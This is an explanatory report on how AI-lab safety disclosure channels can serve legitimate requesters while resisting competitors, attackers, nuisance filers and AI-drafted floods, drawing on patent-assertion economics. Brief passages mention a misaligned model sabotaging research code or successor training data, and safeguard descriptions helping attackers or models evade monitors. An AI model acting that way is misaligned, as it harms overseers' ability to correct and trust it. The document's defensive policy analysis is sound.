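# Designing AI safety disclosure channels that resist strategic and abusive requesters

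## What AI safety disclosure channels are and who misuses them

AI safety disclosure channels are the established routes by which people outside an AI lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI) ask it for safety information, report flaws and incidents to it or to a regulator, or obtain its records. They range from web forms to legally enforceable demands such as subpoenas. Regulators, researchers, journalists, users and the labs' own employees depend on them. A rival firm that wants to know how a lab trains its models can use the same routes, as can a criminal looking for a way past a model's safeguards. The person who reads a message often cannot tell which of these people sent it. The design problem is to serve the channel's intended users while giving everyone else as little as possible.

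AI safety disclosure channels carry inquiries and reports. In an inquiry, a requester asks for information and the holder decides whether to provide it. In a report, a filer submits a complaint or information about a flaw or accident, and the receiver decides what to do about it. Abusive inquiries extract information, while abusive reports mostly waste the receiver's time. Abusive reports can also extract information, because a reply that confirms a weakness is useful to an attacker.

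### Why outsiders need to ask

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know things about their models that outsiders often do not: which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Testing the public product is not enough either, because labs also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

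Those internal systems themselves matter for safety. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that labs now use their models to write research code and generate training data. A model with the wrong goals could plant weaknesses in that code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Outside scrutiny can catch what a lab overlooks. In one case Charnock and colleagues cite, David Rein of the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

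An unsolicited email to an AI lab creates no duty to reply and no deadline, but an established disclosure channel can create both. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch scored labs on safety, emailed questions to several companies. *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman's post about the emails, reports that after a week one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any question. This was a weak test of whether labs answer such emails, because Stein-Perlman had not pressed for answers. The post said it was not meant to shame anyone, and a commenter noted that no company should answer one of the questions, about what Anthropic owes its investors, without consulting lawyers. An Anthropic employee later supplied corrections, including two facts that had not been public.

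### The channels that exist

Eight kinds are in use, and they differ a good deal in who may use them.

- Published safety frameworks and system cards answer common questions in advance. A framework sets out how a lab plans to handle severe risks; a system card describes one model and its test results. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count.
- A contact point takes inquiries. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* serves the EU's AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", meaning firms that build products on another company's model. Visitors start by selecting their role. Journalists and academics are not among the groups it names.
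- A flaw-report inbox takes word that a system behaves unsafely or that someone can make it do so. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* directs anyone with a security issue to send an encrypted report under the company's policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. That is the practice of telling a product's maker about a weakness first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The delay gives the maker time to protect users, and the deadline keeps it from sitting on the report forever.
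- Incident reports go to a regulator. California's SB 53, for example, gives large labs 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Staff whistleblowing lets employees raise an alarm from inside. OpenAI publishes a "Raising Concerns Policy" that explains how its staff can do this.
- Evaluator access lets chosen outsiders test a model for themselves. In 2026 four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) opened their strongest in-house models to METR, which, as Charnock and colleagues note, published a single report on the risks of using such models internally.
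- Public records requests go to government agencies. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the US government's new framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it.
- A subpoena is an order to produce documents or testimony. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has served subpoenas on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

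Private parties can gain a power close to that of a subpoena by suing. During discovery, a stage of the lawsuit, each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. A judge can limit who sees the material and how they use it.

Even a requester with a clear public purpose can struggle to get records from the government. Freedom-of-information law requires government bodies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. It covers a private lab's information only indirectly, through records the lab has given the government or the government has written about the lab. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the group sued four government bodies on September 1, within weeks of requesting records. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the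 National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Requesters who do not sue mostly face long waits. Adam Marshall, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, reports that the federal backlog hit a record high in fiscal 2025 and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

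### What the misusers want

Misusers are best sorted by what they hope to get, because a safeguard that stops one type may not stop another.

A competitor wants the disclosed information itself. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that how a lab divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and that details about a model family can reveal a new training run well before release. Much of this information is a trade secret, meaning that it has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Trade secret protection has no fixed term, unlike a patent, but one careless disclosure can end it.

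An attacker wants weaknesses, and often needs far less material. Charnock and colleagues distinguish a lab's general methods for shaping a model's behavior, which rarely expose a specific weakness, from its safeguards, such as the monitors and filters that catch violations. A precise description of a filter can help someone get around it. They worry that misaligned models, as well as people, could read such descriptions. They base their argument on what the details would reveal, not on past thefts.

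A profit-seeker wants payment and may have no interest in the information. Such a person might send a lab dozens of doubtful flaw reports in the hope that one earns a bug bounty, or threaten a legal claim that is cheaper to settle than to fight. Patent assertion is an established business that uses the second tactic. It makes money by enforcing patents, typically bought from others, against companies that make products. Because a defense is expensive, even a weak patent can bring in a settlement.

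A vexatious filer wants to burden or punish the lab. For example, a user who loses an account might send the same complaint every week to every address the lab publishes. A request is vexatious when its burden is out of proportion to any serious purpose. The term describes the request, not the person, who might report a real flaw the next week.

People who mean no harm can flood a disclosure channel. If a chatbot's dangerous answer spreads on social media, thousands of people may report it on the same day, with the one report of a different and worse fault mixed in among theirs. Machine-written requests make such floods easier to produce, whatever the sender's motive.

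Competitors and profit-seekers are often strategic requesters, people who use a disclosure channel to get information, cause delay or impose a burden for private gain rather than for oversight. But a self-interested complaint can also serve the public. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) takes complaints from firms that build on a lab's model and believe the lab has broken the EU's AI Act. Some of those firms may also compete with the lab's own products, which gives them a commercial reason to complain. Their complaints may still be valid, so a receiver who rejected every self-interested complaint would lose some of the best-informed ones.

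### Harmful release and wrongful refusal

Stein-Perlman asked the labs, among other things, what they do to prevent jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model past its safety rules. An attacker could ask the same question. A detailed answer is a harmful release if the asker misuses it, and silence is a wrongful refusal if the asker was a researcher who would have spotted a gap.

A little arithmetic shows why the two errors pull against each other. Let $p$ be the chance that a requester will misuse an answer, $H$ the harm if so, and $B$ the benefit to oversight if the requester is honest. On average, answering does more good than harm when $(1-p)B > pH$, which is the same as

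$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a detailed answer does one unit of good if the requester is honest and 99 units of harm if the requester is a misuser, so a lab should refuse when the chance of misuse is above 1%. The lab receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them from misusers, but cannot tell which. Each request therefore carries a 5% risk, and the lab should refuse them all, including 950 from honest requesters. Answering them all would instead result in 50 harmful releases. Because the requests look identical, any rule for answering only some of them just exchanges some wrongful refusals for some harmful releases.

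The lab can help more legitimate requesters by screening people or by changing what it sends. Suppose an identity check passes 600 requesters, including three misusers. The risk of misuse in that group is 0.5%, which is below the cutoff, so the lab can answer all of them. Wrongful refusals fall from 950 to 353, but the lab makes three harmful releases. Alternatively, the lab can send a summary. If the summary keeps half the benefit and a fiftieth of the harm, the cutoff rises to about 20% and the lab can send it to all thousand requesters.

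Most serious proposals combine the two. Charnock and colleagues want short public summaries, with sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted evaluators. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would send details of how a lab develops and deploys its models only to government. Information on risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other labs that contribute information of their own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, because a technique for controlling a model's behavior is both a safety measure and a commercial asset. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* considers a similar approach for the models themselves, in which researchers would get the minimum access their work needs through a controlled interface.

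A rule meant to stop bad actors also restricts good ones if it doesn't distinguish between them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found this problem in the labs' terms of service. The companies wrote the terms to deter misuse, but the terms also covered much of what safety researchers do when they probe a model for faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a plainer account of the same work, adds that researchers risked account suspension or legal action, often with no formal way to appeal.

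The formula also leaves open who weighs the harms. A harmful release hurts the lab directly, through a lost advantage or an embarrassing breach, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the public and usually goes unnoticed. A lab that sets the cutoff alone will therefore probably set it too low and refuse too many legitimate requests.

### Secrecy as a form of abuse

Bengio and colleagues name several legitimate reasons for labs to keep information secret, including protecting intellectual property and the security of the model. They add that secrecy can conceal bad practice, such as training on data the lab had no license to use. Outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone which reason a lab has.

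A lab can also formally comply with disclosure rules and still leave people uninformed. EU law requires labs to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, assessed 39 of these summaries and found 20 missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes pages at Google, Anthropic and Mistral that its researchers could find only by chance. Vague promises have a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one framework down because the company wrote only that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" share information with them.

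In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use protective technology to avoid oversight. A company that encrypts messages so that it cannot read them has no readable messages to hand over when subpoenaed. Yew and Judge do not claim that the protection is fake. Encryption can protect users and obstruct a regulator at the same time, which makes this kind of avoidance hard to condemn or prove.

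A channel has to bind the holder of the information as well as the person asking for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, partly does this. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, labs that sign must publish a contact point, keep each version of a model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answer downstream providers within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Those who receive the documentation must keep trade secrets confidential and protect the files against intrusion. These duties cover documents, but European regulators still depended in 2026 on labs to volunteer hands-on access to the most advanced models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Cyber,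 according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

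## Why weak requests pay: the lesson of patent assertion

Sending a weak request makes sense if it takes the sender little time or money but takes the recipient a lot to deal with. Patent law shows how extensively people can use this tactic. Economists have modeled weak lawsuits since the 1980s, and a US agency once compelled a group of patent assertion entities to hand over their private business records.

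A filer who cares only about gain will act when

$$G > c + qF.$$

Here $G$ is the expected gain, which may be money, information or harm to the target. $c$ is the cost of filing, $F$ is the penalty for abuse, and $q$ is the chance of paying that penalty. When the gain is a payment from the target, its size depends on how much the target would have to spend to answer the request.

### A claim with a 2% chance of winning

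In a hypothetical case, a patent owner with a 2% chance of winning at trial sues a software company for $2 million. Filing costs $5,000. To fight, the company must first spend $400,000 on lawyers and document searches. The owner would then have to spend $300,000 to take the case through trial, for an expected judgment of only $40,000, so it would drop the case.

The company knows this and still has a reason to pay. Defending the suit until the owner gives up would cost $400,000, and ignoring it would let the owner win the full $2 million by default. Any settlement below $400,000 is cheaper than either. If the two sides settle at $150,000, the owner clears $145,000 from a suit it would have dropped before trial.

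*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows that a filer who would never go to trial can still extract the target's defense cost or the amount at stake, whichever is smaller. In the paper's example, a $1,000 claim with a 1% chance of success settles for up to $200, the cost of defending against it. A $300 claim with a 70% chance of success also settles for up to $200 if a trial would cost the filer $250. The size of a settlement therefore doesn't reveal whether the claim was any good.

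Settling also protects the filer from penalties, because the case ends before a judge can impose any. A remedy for nuisance suits therefore has to work mainly by making it cheaper for the target to fight. Three remedies do this to different degrees.

Fee shifting makes the loser pay the winner's costs. If the company is certain to recover the $400,000 it spends on its defense, it will offer no settlement, and the patent owner has no reason to file. If judges award fees in only one such case in four, the company expects to bear $300,000 of its costs and will pay up to that much to settle. The most it will pay falls below the $5,000 filing cost only if the chance of an award exceeds 98.75%.

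A deposit secures the money in advance. Suppose the owner must deposit $250,000, which goes toward the company's costs if the owner loses or withdraws. The company's net cost of fighting is then $150,000.

Cheaper early dismissal lowers the cost of defense. Suppose a $20,000 motion ends the case nine times in ten, and the company must also pay the full $400,000 the tenth time. Its expected cost is $20,000 plus a tenth of $400,000, or $60,000.

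| Rule | Most the company will pay | Owner's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $400,000 | $395,000 |
| Loser always pays | $0 | a $5,000 loss |
| Fee award in one case in four | $300,000 | $295,000 |
| $250,000 deposit | $150,000 | $145,000 |
| Early dismissal | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| Deposit and early dismissal | $17,000 | $12,000 |

Only certain fee shifting stops this owner outright. The other remedies reduce the profit, which may be enough in practice because a real filer also has the added expense of buying the patent and finding someone to sue.

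Fee shifting also discourages honest filers. With these numbers, it makes anyone with less than a 57% chance of winning more reluctant to go to trial, including an inventor with an even chance. Rosenberg and Shavell declined to recommend it for reasons like this. Bebchuk and Chang similarly conclude in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that when filers cannot predict the outcome, neither a loser-pays rule nor having each side pay its own legal costs leads them to bring the right suits.

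### Why a threat to sue at a loss can work

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the target pays because it has to spend money before the filer does. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) offers another reason, which is that lawsuits cost money in stages.

If a suit has an expected judgment of 100 and costs each side 140, in two stages of 70, the filer expects to lose 40 by litigating to the end. But once the filer has spent the first 70, continuing costs 70 more and brings in an expected 100, so the filer will continue unless offered a settlement above 30. The target then expects to lose 170 if the suit continues (the judgment plus its own remaining costs). If they split the difference, they settle at 100. That more than covers the filer's first 70, so the filer has reason to start, and the target has reason to pay before the suit begins.

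Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, argue that the result depends on how the parties bargain. Bebchuk gives each side an even chance of making a final, take-it-or-leave-it offer. They point out that in real negotiations the target can answer every demand with an offer of 30, or 31 to be safe. The filer accepts because it can do no better by continuing. Since 30 doesn't cover the first 70, the filer has no reason to start.

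Their logic is hard to fault if everyone calculates correctly, but people don't always do so. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2022), participants dropped losing suits only three-quarters of the time, so a target that counts on the filer to quit will sometimes end up at trial.

Targets also have to guess how strong a claim is. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (He, 2018) models a demand that costs nothing to make, where the filer knows how strong the case is and the target does not. A bluff can work in this model because some filers making the same demand are serious. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews other reasons a bluff can work, including a filer's reputation for going to trial and a fee arrangement under which the lawyer bears the cost.

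### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016) tested these ideas against confidential records from 22 firms, covering January 2009 to September 2014. The agency used its legal power to compel answers, so it could see licenses and revenues that court files don't show. The data are now more than a decade old.

Four of the firms negotiated licenses to large collections of patents, often without suing, and earned about 80% of the revenue, or $3.2 billion. The other 18, which the FTC called litigation entities, typically sued first and settled soon afterward. They brought 96% of the suits but earned about 20% of the revenue.

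Seventy-seven percent of the litigation entities' licenses brought in less than $300,000 each. In a survey, patent lawyers put the cost of defending such a suit through discovery at $300,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the amount at stake. The FTC concluded that the pattern was consistent with nuisance litigation, and that discovery costs, rather than the technology's value, might be setting the price. Discovery is also a heavier burden for a company that makes products, which has engineers' files and sales records to search, than for a firm that only owns patents and has few documents. Such a firm also has no products to countersue over.

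In *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Abbott (2016) objected that a license under $300,000 may be a fair price for a modest invention. Abbott added that the sample was small and that the FTC had not reported what assertion cost or how much of the money reached inventors.

The objection about price is right, and Rosenberg and Shavell's two $200 settlements show why. The 77% figure doesn't establish how many of the claims were weak. The finding that 93% of these licenses followed a lawsuit doesn't either, because the owner of a good patent also sues when a company refuses to pay. Better evidence would be how the patents fared when judges examined them, or what their original owners would have charged, though the FTC said it lacked the data to estimate what those owners would have charged. But the argument for cutting discovery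 costs still holds. If defense costs set the price of strong and weak claims alike, lowering those costs brings both prices closer to what the claims are worth.

### The remedies and what followed

The US Supreme Court made attorney fee awards easier to get in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014). Patent law lets judges award fees in "exceptional" cases, and lower courts had usually required a claim that was both baseless and brought in bad faith. After the ruling, a case could qualify if it stood out for its weakness or for the unreasonable way a party had litigated it.

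The threat is still limited. Targets that settle get no award, and 66% of the litigation entities' cases in the FTC's study settled within a year. Even a target that wins may be unable to collect. The FTC observed that litigation entities typically created a new company for each set of patents and operated with little or no working capital.

Fee awards have not ended patent assertion. RPX's *NPE and OpCo Filings Increased for Second Year in a Row* (2026) reports that non-practicing entities, a broader group that includes inventors enforcing their own patents, added 2,236 defendants to their campaigns in 2025, 18.7% more than in 2024. These totals don't show whether there would have been even more without *Octane*.

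Idaho's 2014 law is one of nearly three dozen state statutes meant to curb bad-faith demand letters, according to MLex's *U.S. Court Keeps Cards Close to the Vest* (2025). Laws that reach only letters would miss much of the problem, because the FTC found no firm in its study making small sums from letters alone. Idaho's law also covers lawsuits. A judge who finds a "reasonable likelihood" of bad faith must require a bond, though the legal news site JD Supra notes that the judge can waive it for a filer who shows enough assets or another good reason.

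The chipmaker Micron used that law after a firm called Katana sued it over three expired patents. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho granted Micron's request for a bond, which the judge set at $8 million. Katana and Longhorn, the company that allegedly controlled it, appealed, arguing that federal patent law overrides the state law. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Dismisses Appeal of $8 Million Bond in Micron Patent Case* (2025) reports that the appeals court dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025. The dismissal left the bond in place without settling whether federal law overrides the state law.

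Disclosing who is behind a claim helps its target find the person with the money. In April 2022 a federal judge in Delaware, Colm Connolly, ordered parties to reveal outside funding. Delaware's share of US patent cases fell from 22.2% in 2017–2020 to 11.1% in 2025, according to a Texas A&M study summarized by Unified Patents, a group that challenges patents on behalf of member companies. The share in the Eastern District of Texas, which had no such rule, rose to 29.1%. Other things changed over those years, so the order may explain only part of the shift, but the shift is what one would expect if filers with something to hide can choose their court. Some may stay and not comply. RPX's *Q4 in Review* (2026) describes high-volume plaintiffs that appeared to ignore their disclosure duties.

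Congress created a cheaper way to challenge weak patents, called inter partes review. Since 2012, anyone except a patent's owner has been able to use it to ask the patent office to cancel the patent. This lowers a target's defense cost, much as early dismissal does in the example, but it also lets people who aren't targets challenge patents for profit. Around 2015, the hedge-fund manager Kyle Bass challenged drug companies' patents while betting that their shares would fall. A petition could make money as soon as it frightened investors, whether or not the patent survived. Because the gain came from the stock market, the target's defense cost no longer capped it.

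A 2011 House report, quoted in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), warned against using the new procedures as "tools for harassment". C4IP, which campaigns for stronger patent rights, points out that 54% of petitions challenge a patent that other petitions also challenge. That is weak evidence of harassment, since an owner who sues ten companies can expect several of them to challenge the patent.

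In 2025 the patent office made reviews much harder to get. It began refusing more petitions on grounds unrelated to the patent's validity, and its director took over deciding whether to open each review. In October it restored a strict rule that challengers must name every real party in interest (everyone on whose behalf they are acting) before a review can begin, as Mondaq's *A New Old Rule* explains. The share of petitions granted fell from 81.8% in January 2025 to 19.4% in August, according to Unified Patents. Petitions fell from 698 in the first half of 2025 to 174 in the first half of 2026.

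Many challengers switched to reexamination, an older procedure in which the requester takes no further part after filing. Reexamination requests rose from 226 to 594 over the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, Unified could not identify who was behind 18% of requests, up from 6% in the first half of the year. Some challengers may have been avoiding the new identity rule, but one quarter of data is weak evidence of that.

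The switch offset only part of the loss. Challenges across all the office's procedures fell 27% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same period a year earlier. The restrictions that discouraged abusive petitions had also discouraged companies defending themselves against weak patents. Suits by non-practicing entities held steady over the same months, and in the third quarter they accounted for 650 of the 1,166 new patent cases.

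The office has since become somewhat more willing to grant reviews. It granted 57% of review requests in the third quarter of 2026, though it decided only 96. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that from November 16, panels of patent judges again decide whether a challenge is strong enough to proceed. The director can still refuse on other grounds. A proposed rule would require refusal on some of those grounds, such as when a court has already upheld the same patent claims. The rule was still not final in mid-October, according to *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026).

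### When the prize is information or delay

A person who sends an AI lab a safety inquiry usually can't hope for a settlement. Rosenberg and Shavell (2004), in *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, proposed creating the same situation in court by letting defendants ask judges not to enforce settlements. A filer who couldn't be paid off would have no reason to bring a nuisance suit. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replied that the rule would keep out good claims too. For a lab, the absence of a settlement removes only one of a requester's possible motives, as it did with Bass's petitions. The inequality at the start of this section still applies, but each kind of prize calls for a different defense.

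A competitor can use weak requests to get information. In another invented example, a rival sends a lab 200 machine-written questions at $5 each. Each has a 2% chance of revealing a detail worth $10,000, so the rival spends $1,000 to get information worth $40,000 on average. The lab would have to charge about $195 per question to make this unprofitable, and a graduate student with one question would have to pay the same fee. The lab could instead answer with summaries worth a fiftieth as much to the rival, which would still give the student an answer, though a less detailed one. Each question would then bring the rival $4 on average and cost $5.

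If filing a complaint with a regulator automatically held up a model's release, a rival could profit from the delay even if it expected to lose the complaint. The regulator can remove most of that incentive by holding up a release only after a first check finds some substance in the complaint. This is risky if the model is dangerous, so the first check has to be fast.

For a vexatious filer, the lab's cost of answering is the prize itself, and a quick, cheap refusal reduces it directly.

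Some patent remedies suit disclosure channels better than others. Fee shifting needs a judge and a losing side, and an inquiry has neither. A deposit would burden students and whistleblowers most. Asking who is behind a request is more useful here than in patent law, because a patent's weakness doesn't depend on who owns it, but a safety detail that is harmless for a researcher to have can be valuable to a competitor. Employees who report a danger may need to stay anonymous, though, so the question suits requests for information better than reports. A competitor could also avoid the question by going to another lab, or to a regulator with the same records, that doesn't ask it, much as patent owners appear to have avoided Delaware.

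Nuisance suits work because a defendant who does nothing loses. A disclosure channel would create the same pressure if missing a deadline meant automatic release. Requiring a reply on time, but allowing a reasoned refusal, protects honest requesters without releasing information by default.

Bug bounties are the exception because they pay people who submit reports. A lab that pays $500 to close a doubtful flaw report because checking it would cost $2,000 is in the same position as the software company that settled for $150,000. Rosenberg and Shavell suggest that a defendant who expects many such claims could fight some at a loss to earn a reputation for toughness, or spread the cost of preparation across them. If 1,000 similar suits rest on the same facts, $20,000 of common preparation plus $50 per case brings the defense cost down to $70 each. A lab could similarly build an automated test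 once and run it on every report of the same kind.

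## Handling floods of requests

Writing a complaint or records request that an official would take seriously used to take hours, because the writer had to find the right law, work out what to ask for and put it in formal language. That effort was an unplanned safeguard, since most people with a mild grievance never got around to filing. A chatbot can now do the writing in a minute. In the inequality for when a filer acts, $G > c + qF$, the effort of filing, $c$, has fallen sharply while the gain, $G$, has stayed the same.

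Suppose a request takes three hours to write and people value their time at $20 an hour. Only those who expect more than $60 of benefit will file. If a chatbot cuts the work to six minutes, the cutoff drops to $2, and people who expect between $2 and $60 of benefit, most of them honest, may now file too.

The receiving office's weekly workload is $N \times t$, where $N$ is the number of requests that week and $t$ is the hours each one takes. A backlog grows whenever the workload exceeds the staff's available hours. An office with 60 staff hours a week and 66 hours of incoming work falls 312 hours behind in a year, which is more than five weeks of work for the whole staff.

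AI drafting can raise both $N$ and $t$. The UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to records staff, requests written with AI can be very long and repetitive, ask for more information, and make it harder to see what the requester wants. These problems continue after the first reply if the requester also uses AI to read and answer emails about the request.

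### Eighty-four suspected floods

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for "agentic flooding", which they define as an increase in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. For each country, a language model with web search listed services in the same 13 areas, such as courts, taxes and freedom of information, for a total of 2,288 candidates. Language models then gathered and critiqued the evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer made the final decision.

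A service qualified if AI could plausibly make filing easier, evidence showed that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI for the change. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 90%. Half the cases showed both changes. In 34 cases, requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous, and in eight they only became more numerous. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, have received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. Some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

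In 87% of the 84 cases, AI only made legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. Most people appeared to act in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organized campaigns that mass-filed records requests or challenges to voters' registrations. Ten of the cases were regulatory complaints, the category closest to a complaint about an AI lab.

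The study can't show that AI caused any of the surges, or how common they are. Cases entered the dataset only if someone had publicly blamed AI, so it misses floods that nobody noticed and may include some where an official wanted an excuse for a backlog. Only 25 cases include volume figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The 90% figure may also be too high for floods in general, because officials can recognize AI prose in a long letter but can't tell when a chatbot has filled in a short form.

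US records staff face the same difficulty. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 people who handle, or recently handled, federal freedom-of-information requests. Forty-six percent said they had received AI-generated requests, and 50% didn't know whether they had. Of those who had, 58% estimated that a tenth or less of the requests they received were AI-generated. They looked for oddly formal wording, nearly correct legal citations, and batches of up to 100 requests arriving within seconds. The report notes that simple scripts could send requests that fast long before chatbots, so speed is a sign of automation more than of AI.

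Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) gives a higher estimate from David Cuillier of the University of Florida, who served on the subcommittee that ran the survey. He concluded that AI had at least partly written 29% or more of the requests to the Department of Education in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. His estimate covers one agency in one month, several months after the survey, and staff probably overlook AI text that a person has edited. The figure also doesn't show that AI caused the department's long delays, since the department lost 54% of its records staff.

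### Limits, identity checks and forms

Suppose an office has two employees who can together spend 60 hours a week on requests. In a normal week it receives 20 requests, and each takes three hours. In a flood of many requests, 60 arrive in a week, 30 from ordinary people and 30 from one filer using ten names. In a flood of long requests, the office still receives 20 from 20 people, but each takes nine hours. Either flood creates 180 hours of work.

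| Measure | Hours of work, flood of numbers | Hours of work, flood of length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 |
| One request per name per week | 120 | 180 |
| The same limit with an identity check | 93 | 180 |
| A form that holds each request to four hours' work | 180 | 80 |
| AI help that halves the time per request | 90 | 90 |

An office needs to limit both the number of requests each person can make and the hours it spends on each request if it wants to bound what one person can demand. A limit on number alone would still allow a single 4,000-page letter, which would take 133 hours to read at two minutes a page. The sender could get around a limit on hours alone by splitting the letter into 40 shorter ones. With both limits, for example two requests a month and ten hours per request, one person could take up at most 20 hours a month.

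Identity checks stop filers from getting around such limits by inventing names. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems partly for this reason. The checks don't help against a campaign that recruits 500 real people.

A captcha, a puzzle meant to show that a visitor is human, is cheaper but protects less. Some US agencies have put captchas on their request portals, although Schmitz and colleagues note that the puzzles no longer reliably distinguish people from machines. Even a perfect captcha would have let through most of the floods in their study, because a person was there to solve it and paste in the text.

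Structured forms shorten messages and let software group similar ones. A lab's form could ask which model the message concerns, what happened and what the sender wants, with a word limit for each answer. But an easy form also attracts more messages. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports, and a respondent to the US survey complained of requests containing only the word "hello". The form also needs one open box, because its questions may not cover a new kind of fault.

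### Fees, and Australia's attempt to bring them back

Fees also raise $c$, and an office that already takes payments can introduce them quickly. They mainly reduce the number of requests rather than their length, since a flat fee is the same for a one-line question as for a 4,000-page letter.

Fees also deter people with little money more than well-funded abusers. At $50 a request, a student whose question would earn them nothing may give up, while a campaign with $50,000 to spend on tying up the office can submit 1,000 requests. At three hours each, those requests would occupy one employee for nearly two years. Waiving the fee for people who can't afford it would help the student, but checking who qualifies also takes staff time.

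Australia's government tried to bring back application fees for freedom-of-information requests in 2025, citing delays and a rise in vexatious and automated requests. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected fees of A$30 to A$58. The bill would also have banned anonymous and pseudonymous requests and required people to disclose when they were asking on someone else's behalf. It would have let agencies stop work on a request after 40 hours.

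The bill passed the lower house on November 6, 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), but not the Senate. The opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups objected, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, withdrew it on March 5, 2026, as InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports. Gallagher said the bill was meant to modernize the process, reduce the time and money spent on requests, and protect public servants from abuse. In *FOI Amendment Bill withdrawn*, John Pane of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia quotes these remarks and calls them doublespeak.

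Clancy Moore, head of Transparency International Australia, made the more useful criticism in LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*. Moore says the bill would have created new barriers for journalists and ordinary people, but that dropping it leaves the system still slow and under-resourced.

Australia's fees never took effect, so they provide no evidence on whether fees stop floods of AI-written requests. Schmitz and colleagues at one point list the reintroduction of these fees among responses that appear effective, but their study didn't measure the results of any government's response. Their broader claim that friction works is based on earlier surges in demand.

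### More staff and AI help

Hiring more staff can deal with either kind of flood, but it is expensive. The invented office would need four more employees to keep up with 180 hours of work a week. Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reports that the law department of Chautauqua County, New York, asked for one more paralegal, at a cost of $105,982, and that the county blamed AI for the need. Hiring is also slow, and the office would still have to pay the new staff if requests fell.

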